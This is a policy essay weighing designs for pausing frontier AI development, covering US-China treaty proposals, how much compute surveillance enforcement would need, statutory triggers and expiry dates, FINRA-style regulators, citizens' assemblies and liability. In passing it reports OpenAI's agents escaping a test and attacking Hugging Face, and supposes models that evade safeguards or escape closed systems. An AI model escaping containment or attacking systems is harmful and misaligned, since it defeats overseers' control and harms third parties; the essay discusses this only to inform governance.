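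The treaty would also prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect, so inspectors would have to watch researchers as well as chips. Its drafters acknowledge that it would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up America's lead, hurting industry and financial markets, and risking leaks of secrets to inspectors. They also see some risk that it would help authoritarians, though a smaller one than if the race continued.

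Amodei would keep up the pressure on China while talking to it. In his September essay, he asks Washington to deny China chips and chipmaking machines, and to crack down on smuggling, unauthorised distillation and Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. None of this needs Beijing's consent, because customs officers, chip sellers and cloud companies can do the checking. Embedded evaluators would check the American companies. Amodei also wants global coordination "to the extent this is possible", but Shultz notes that in a television interview Amodei would say only that the two countries could probably agree to ban the use of AI for bioterrorism.

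In *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, Betz (2026) reports that Amodei said on 7 December he would support a pause on frontier development only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. A week earlier, he had called pausing infeasible and undesirable. His condition is so hard to meet that his position may have changed less than the headline suggests.

| Design | What it limits | What someone must inspect | Who could verify |
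|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | The pace of AI research, then any progress beyond expert level | Declared data centres, monitoring devices and published research | Each government at home, with other countries checking |
| The institute's treaty | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP and some research | Nearly all AI chips, how owners use them, and researchers' work | Inspectors for a coalition led by the US and China |
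| Amodei's plan | The American pace, and China's access to chips and models | Chip sales, cloud customers and American companies | US officials and embedded evaluators, but in China only if Beijing agreed |

Amodei's plan is the easiest to start, but it gives China the least reason to cooperate. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese commentator whom Stan quotes, complains that Amodei admits he will need China's help while openly trying to widen the American lead. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, accept that China won't agree to permanent second place. They would use the threat of throttling China to get a mutual deal. That threat works only if the United States would drop it in return for an agreement, but Amodei wants to hold "the line on export controls" throughout.

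Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues for a longer American lead, which would allow more time to manage the risks and strengthen Washington's position in negotiations. But a longer lead could also frighten Beijing. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to human-level AI, they might move against Taiwan or sabotage the American projects before it was too late.

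### How much surveillance would enforcement need?

Critics also object that, even if the major powers agreed to a pause, enforcing it worldwide would require surveillance of computing everywhere and an international authority strong enough to act on the findings.

The United States and China together control about 90% of AI compute, so at present those two governments could do most of the enforcement. That would change if dangerous models could be trained with fewer chips. Suppose that training one takes 100,000 chips for three months today, and that better algorithms cut the number needed each year to a third of the previous year's number. The table assumes 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its cooling.

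| Years from now | Chips needed | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 140 megawatts |
| 2 | 11,100 | 16 megawatts |
| 4 | 1,230 | 1.7 megawatts |
| 6 | 137 | 190 kilowatts |
| 8 | 15 | 21 kilowatts |

At first, inspectors are looking for a cluster that uses as much power as a small city. Six years later, the cluster they are looking for would fit in an ordinary office building, and after eight years it would be small enough to fall outside the institute's treaty. To find it, governments would need a register of every powerful chip, reports from electricity and cloud companies, and the right to search private buildings. Plan A similarly assumes that untrackable compute will become feasible in about ten years.

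Governments could postpone the problem by slowing research on algorithms. If the number of chips needed fell by only a third each year, it would take about 22 years to drop below 16. That delay is a good reason for the treaty to restrict research. But chips leave customs records and use electricity, while an algorithm can be a few pages of text. A government that seriously tried to stop people from discovering better algorithms would have to monitor what scientists wrote and said to one another.

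Cheaper training would also increase the pressure for a central authority. Two countries can watch each other, but if 20 countries could build a dangerous model, there would be 190 pairs to monitor, and it would be simpler to give the job to one inspectorate. Al Ramiah and colleagues model their scheme on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Amir thinks nuclear arms control is a good model for rules but a poor one for enforcement, because inspectors can't examine an AI model the way they can examine a centrifuge. They could inspect data centres instead, but this works only while the data centres are large.

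International inspectors with wide search powers could abuse them just as national officials could, and citizens would find it harder to vote them out. Plan A largely avoids this danger by leaving enforcement to governments, but then nobody can compel a major power to comply. A pause of a year or two would need little of this inspection and enforcement, so the objection is much stronger against a pause meant to last for decades.

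Amir would give up on a pause and start with restraints that benefit each country even if its rivals ignore them. He suggests requiring a human to authorise any use of lethal force and setting up emergency hotlines between governments, neither of which would slow AI development.

### The September hotline and Trump's refusal

The United States and China have agreed on little more than a direct channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced the channel after President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, and Beijing did not immediately comment on the announcement. The two presidents also agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and ABC News' *China and the US agree to set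 up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that they will speed up work on military crisis communications. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Xi said AI must develop under human control, whereas Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity.

The hotline could be valuable in an accident. If American AI agents escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese hospital, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, American officials could quickly explain that nobody had ordered the attack. But the hotline sets no limits on either country and gives neither a right to inspect the other.

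Hopes that more would come of it soon faded. By 2 October, a week after the summit, Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Instead, he offered his voluntary accord with six American companies.

IFP wants the government to use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for rapid gains in capability and to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. This would commit neither country to a pause, but a pause isn't possible until somebody does this work. Kokotajlo and his colleagues put the chance of Plan A or something like it at only 5–20%. The technology to verify it would take one to two years to develop, and Kokotajlo's median estimate for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. If engineers started in January 2027, they would finish between about a year before that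 date and just after it.

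## Ways to limit the power to pause

Even under an agreement with China, American officials would enforce the pause on American companies, so their discretion would still matter. Congress could limit it by writing rules that officials must follow when they stop a company, or by giving part of the decision to someone else. Most of these limits would make decisions slower or less accurate, and a law that contained all of them might make decisions too slow to stop anything.

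### Fixed triggers and expiry dates

A measurable trigger in the statute limits officials' discretion more than any other safeguard does. It also causes no delay, because a company can check for itself whether a training run is over the threshold.

A threshold fixed in law can quickly become inaccurate. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives the example of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, but the bill's threshold would still have been out of date within a year.

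Winter and Bullock would let an agency define which models the law covers, because Congress is slow and passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. To stop the agency from aiming the compute limit at one company, Congress could let it change the limit only once a year and apply each change only to training runs that start at least six months later. The limit might then be 18 months out of date. If better algorithms tripled what developers got from their compute each year, a run of the same size would be about five times as effective by then.

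Some triggers are hard to define. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asks whether a pause on recursive self-improvement would bar engineers from using a coding agent on the software that trains the next model, or from having an agent run experiments and select the best results. Lorica is sceptical of new AI regulation, but supporters of a pause also need to answer these questions, because AI already writes much of the leading companies' code.

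An automatic expiry date addresses the fear that a pause will become permanent. The pause ends on a set day unless Congress votes to extend it, so its supporters have to win a vote to keep it in place. Because Congress passes so few laws, it matters a great deal which side needs to pass one.

Expiry dates have a mixed record of limiting government powers. In 2008, Congress set one for Section 702, which lets American intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants, and it renewed the power in 2012, 2018 and 2024. But it let another surveillance power, Section 215 of the Patriot Act, lapse in 2020. An expiry date forces Congress to debate a power again, but doesn't determine whether the power ends. The date also isn't tied to the level of danger, so a deadlocked Congress could let a pause end just as researchers found a serious fault.

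Congress could set different expiration dates for different powers. An order against one company might lapse after a month unless a judge extended it, a general pause after a year, and the pause authority itself after five years. The five-year limit would address Higgs's worry about emergency powers that remain after the emergency ends.

### Reasons, courts and equal treatment

Officials who must publish their reasons find it harder to use safety as a pretext, because outsiders can compare those reasons with how the officials treated other companies. In June, the government gave Anthropic neither specific reasons nor a published standard. A good law would require officials to publish the standard before they use it and their reasons afterwards.

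Publishing the reasons for a pause takes a little time and could help attackers, for instance by revealing how a jailbreak works. Officials could publish a summary and show the full evidence to a judge and to company lawyers with security clearance. A summary that mentions only "severe cyber risk" would be useless, so the law should require officials to name the test and report how comparable models scored on it.

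An official can avoid these limits on pause orders by phoning a company with a request instead. Congress could require officials to record every request to delay or restrict a model and report it to a congressional committee within a week. Some officials would still make unrecorded requests, but they would be breaking the law, and a company that kept its own notes could prove it.

A company also needs a quick way to challenge an order. Frazier (2026), in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, suggests fixed deadlines for an agency to review its decision and a designated federal court for appeals. Congress would also decide in advance whether a company could release its model under interim safeguards while it appealed. Even a few weeks' delay matters because, according to Dean Ball (quoted in Willison, 2026), AI companies earn their best margins in the few months after a release,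 before competitors catch up. In the earlier example of an official threatening a company, shortening the court's review from 60 days to seven reduced the value of his threat by almost 90%.

A judge who has a week to settle a technical dispute will make more mistakes than one who has a year. Interim safeguards reduce the harm from those mistakes, unless the danger is that the model will get around the safeguards.

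Equal treatment makes it harder to single out one company. Rasser wants the same process for every developer whose models raise comparable security questions. A general limit goes further, because an official who wants to hurt one company must also hurt those he favors, and they will complain. But a general halt also stops careful companies. If only one of five companies has failed to contain its agents, the other four lose time needlessly. For faults in a particular model, giving every company's model the same test is enough.

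Congress can also separate the people who assess a model from the official who can halt it. An official with a grudge could then halt a model only if people who may not share the grudge found it dangerous. This extra step delays a halt, and it does more to prevent unjustified halts than to prevent officials from ignoring a real danger. The law could therefore give the official five days after a finding of danger to act or explain publicly why he had not.

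### Independent auditors

Ball proposed a different reform in June. According to SmarterX, an AI education company, he wants the government to stop regulating individual models and instead regulate the companies that make them. Government-certified auditors would check whether each company follows its own published safety framework. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) made a similar argument a year earlier in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, recommending that statutes cover large developers rather than particular models or their uses.

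Under this system officials would not have to approve each release, so they would have fewer chances to demand favours. But a company could pass its audit by writing a permissive framework. A reader who commented on Ball's blog, Hyperdimensional, said Ball expects frameworks to converge with experience. The reader suggested that auditors meanwhile look for evidence of what a company had given up for safety, such as a performance gain it had declined. A company that only met its own low standard would have little such evidence, though the reader conceded that companies could game this too.

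Ball announced in June that he was joining OpenAI (The Cognitive Revolution, *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*), so he now has an interest in how the government regulates AI companies. But he already held this view in 2025, so the job doesn't explain it.

Auditors also have trouble keeping up with AI systems, which are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, as Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* This is a bigger problem for judging how dangerous a model is than for checking facts, such as how many chips a training run used. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that independent auditors can verify. If so, auditors would be most useful for enforcing fixed limits, though someone with legal power would still have to stop a company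 that broke one.

### A FINRA for AI

By July 2026, Google, Hassabis and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had all backed a regulator modelled on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. FINRA is a private nonprofit that writes and enforces rules for American securities brokers. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. Most brokers have to belong to FINRA, so expulsion can put a firm out of business.

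*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) describes in detail a private regulator supervised by a government agency. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP would have to join, and their models would have to pass safety tests before being used, even inside the company. A company could appeal a decision to the regulator's board, then to the supervising agency, and then to a federal court. Thomas thinks a private body could hire better staff than a government agency could, because good AI engineers cost about $1 million a year and Congress does not let civil servants earn that much.

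Several parts of the design are meant to keep the industry from capturing the regulator. Independent board members would outnumber industry members by two or three, and each would need the support of both groups. The supervising agency would set the threshold for membership, since existing members might set it to suit themselves. A levy on compute providers would provide the funding, which would dilute any one developer's influence.

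Thomas also wants to protect AI rules from the president, who can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will. Under his plan, only the board could remove its own members.

This independence creates a constitutional problem. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that FINRA itself is unconstitutional. The Appointments Clause sets out how the government must appoint officers who wield executive power, often with the Senate's consent, but FINRA's officials enforce federal law without such an appointment. Morgan works for the Washington Legal Foundation, which has made this argument in a pending case. If he is right, Congress can't give a private AI board the power to halt a company, however well the board is designed.

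Kevin Frazier's doubts hold even if FINRA is constitutional. Courts allow private bodies to help regulate an industry if public officials keep the final say, and expect closer supervision when the private body has more power to coerce. In 2024, a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not use a fast-track process to expel the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the case. An order that stopped an AI company from releasing its main product could do damage similar to expulsion, so it would probably need a similar review. But each added review brings back the delay that a private regulator was supposed to avoid.

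Frazier thinks the history of securities regulation shows what this leads to. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, said the government would keep "the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". In 1975, Congress gave the SEC much more control over the private regulators' rules and decisions.

Frazier would therefore divide the work among private bodies, each specialising in one danger and answering to an agency that already deals with it. The body for cybersecurity might answer to CISA, and the one for biological risks to the health department. CAISI would set the capability thresholds and minimum tests, so that companies would gain little by choosing the most lenient body. The private bodies could test models and recommend remedies, but the government would have to order any suspension itself or promptly review it before it took effect.

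Frazier's division of roles seems safer than giving a power as severe as a pause to a single private regulator. It loses some of the independence Thomas wanted, because the official who signs the order would again answer to the president. But an official who halted a model after independent testers had found it safe would find the order hard to defend in court.

### Landemore's citizens' assembly

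Testers can estimate how likely a model is to cause a disaster, but they can't work out from their expertise how much risk the public should accept. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, propose putting that question to a global citizens' assembly that is independent of AI companies and governments. In such assemblies, ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, hear from experts and deliberate before they make recommendations.

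Landemore and Tang see the AI race as a stag hunt. They argue that when companies engage the evaluators and set the risk thresholds, the evaluations can't reassure a rival company or government, so the parties also need a witness they all trust.

A global assembly takes time to organise. In August, Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* proposed starting with a consultation run by AI models, which could produce a draft within months. Participants would then improve the draft through online discussions, and national assemblies would feed into a global one. Landemore admits that the quick version would be less representative and that the AI models might distort people's views. The result would not be legally binding. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which still has some influence even though governments often violate it.

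An assembly could be valuable for deciding in advance how much risk is acceptable and what must happen before a pause ends, because officials who fear blame may judge both badly. It would be no use in an emergency like the one in June, and Beijing might not trust an assembly it did not control.

### A secret and disputed warning

A hypothetical case shows how different ways of deciding whether to pause go wrong. A company has trained a model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and uses it internally but has not released it. An intelligence agency with a secret source tells an official that the model can break into the systems that control power grids. The company's own tests found no such ability, and experts who have seen some of the evidence disagree.

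Under a fixed limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, the official can do nothing. That is the right result if the warning is false, and it protects the company from a malicious tip. But if the warning is true, the rule does nothing about the danger, and it might also stop a larger, harmless model.

If the law leaves the decision to an official, he can act the same day. But he will have heard mainly from the agency, and people will blame him more for a blackout than for a late product, so he will tend to pause too many models. If he dislikes the company, outsiders can't tell whether that affected his decision.

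An independent panel of experts with security clearance could hear both sides and order new tests. It would make fewer mistakes but might take a month, and the company would keep using the model in the meantime. The panel would need its own access to the model. If it saw only the agency's evidence, it would probably repeat the official's mistakes.

The table gives invented results for 100 such warnings, of which 20 are true. The panel recognises 18 of the 20 dangerous models, but three of those do serious damage before it decides.

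| Who decides | Dangerous models stopped in time | Dangerous models not stopped in time | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute rule | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Official | 18 | 2 | 32 |
| Panel, after a month | 15 | 5 | 8 |
| Automatic one-month hold, then the panel | 18 | 2 | 80 for a month, and 8 for longer |

All 100 models are below the compute limit. A much lower limit would have stopped all of them, including the 80 safe ones, because the rule does not depend on the warning.

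The hold stops as many dangerous models as the official does, but it delays far fewer safe ones for more than a month. If a month's delay costs each of the 80 safe projects $150 million, the holds cost $12 billion. They prevent three accidents, so they are worthwhile if the average accident would do more than $4 billion of damage. Competitors may also file false warnings to trigger an automatic hold. The law could require a named official to vouch for each warning and allow only one hold per model unless the panel agreed to another.

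Milder measures would make a hold cheaper. Rasser wants Congress to create an AI security review agency with emergency remedies proportionate to the problem, so that officials have options between doing nothing and a shutdown. In this case, the agency might first make the company disconnect the model from the internet and record everything it does. It might then forbid using the model to build its successor, and it would stop all use only if the panel confirmed the danger. If the first step worked as well as a full hold and cost a tenth as much, it would be worthwhile for accidents costing more than $400 million. But the first step might not work against a model that is good at escaping from closed systems. Officials might also use mild measures too often, because few people would object.

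Rasser expects critics to say that industry or politicians would capture such an agency. He replies that the present system is already open to capture, as Amazon's part in the June order showed. The agency he proposes would still need protection from the same pressures, and he asks for safeguards against capture and enough money to do the job.

### Building the capacity to regulate

Officials would handle the hypothetical warning better if the government already had people who could test the model. Winter and Bullock propose building this capacity now and avoiding heavy regulation until it is clearly necessary. They call the strategy "radical optionality" because it keeps governments' options open and because they would support spending almost any amount on it.

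Winter and Bullock want AI companies to report test results and security measures to the government, and the law to protect employees who report serious dangers. An abandoned reporting rule from the Biden administration would have required little more than an email every few months from each of about five companies. Winter and Bullock also want governments to hire more experts and keep a reserve of private-sector specialists for emergencies. Britain gives its AI Security Institute roughly ten times as much money as CAISI receives, and they think even that is far too little.

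Winter and Bullock deliberately leave new emergency powers out of their proposal. They accept that such powers could be vital if a model escaped control, but they fear that a government would use them against its political enemies, and they cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. A critic might say that any increase in government capacity tempts officials to intervene. Winter and Bullock reply that test results and expert staff are hard to abuse, and that elected politicians should supervise the agencies.

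This answer is good but incomplete, because officials may not use the capacity they have. When the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic in June, it already had CAISI, but no law required it to get CAISI's assessment first. Besides adding the new capacity, Congress would have to require officials to consult the experts.

Timing is a harder problem. Winter and Bullock, writing in April 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, say that building institutions takes years. They accept that preparation may not be enough once transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing. Someone who thinks we have already reached that point could agree with their whole argument and still want a pause authority now.

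### Can liability replace a pause authority?

Some opponents of a pause think courts and voluntary standards are sufficient. Frazier (2026), in *A Constitutional Yellow Light on a FINRA for AI*, would confine new AI governance to clear market failures and to cases where legal uncertainty holds back important development. Londoño (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, adds that any heavy-handed legislation would have to survive President Trump's veto.

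Liability has advantages over a pause authority. No official has to predict which model will be dangerous. The company, which knows its model best, decides whether to release it and pays damages if the decision was careless. Officials have no power to order a halt, so they can't threaten one to demand favours. Voluntary standards can help too, because engineers can update them quickly and a court can use them to judge whether a company took reasonable care.

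The usual reply is that liability comes too late for a catastrophe. Thomas writes that catastrophic risks "demand ex ante intervention", meaning action before the harm. Fear of a lawsuit can make a company careful in advance, but only up to the amount it could pay, and there would be no lawsuit at all if the disaster killed everyone. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could spend $50 billion on a precaution that lowers the chance of a $20 trillion disaster by one percentage point. The precaution would prevent $200 billion of expected harm, but it would save the company at most $10 billion, because the company can't lose more than its $1 trillion. A company that looks only at the money won't pay for it.

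Courts could correct part of this by awarding extra damages for small accidents that could easily have become disasters. The attack on Hugging Face would then have cost OpenAI far more than the damage it did. But a judge would have to estimate how close the accident came to becoming a disaster, which is the same kind of judgement that critics don't trust officials to make.

Liability is probably enough for harms that a company can pay for, such as those caused by a faulty medical chatbot or a stolen customer database. Congress could leave those harms to the courts and allow a pause only for dangers so large that no company could pay for the damage.
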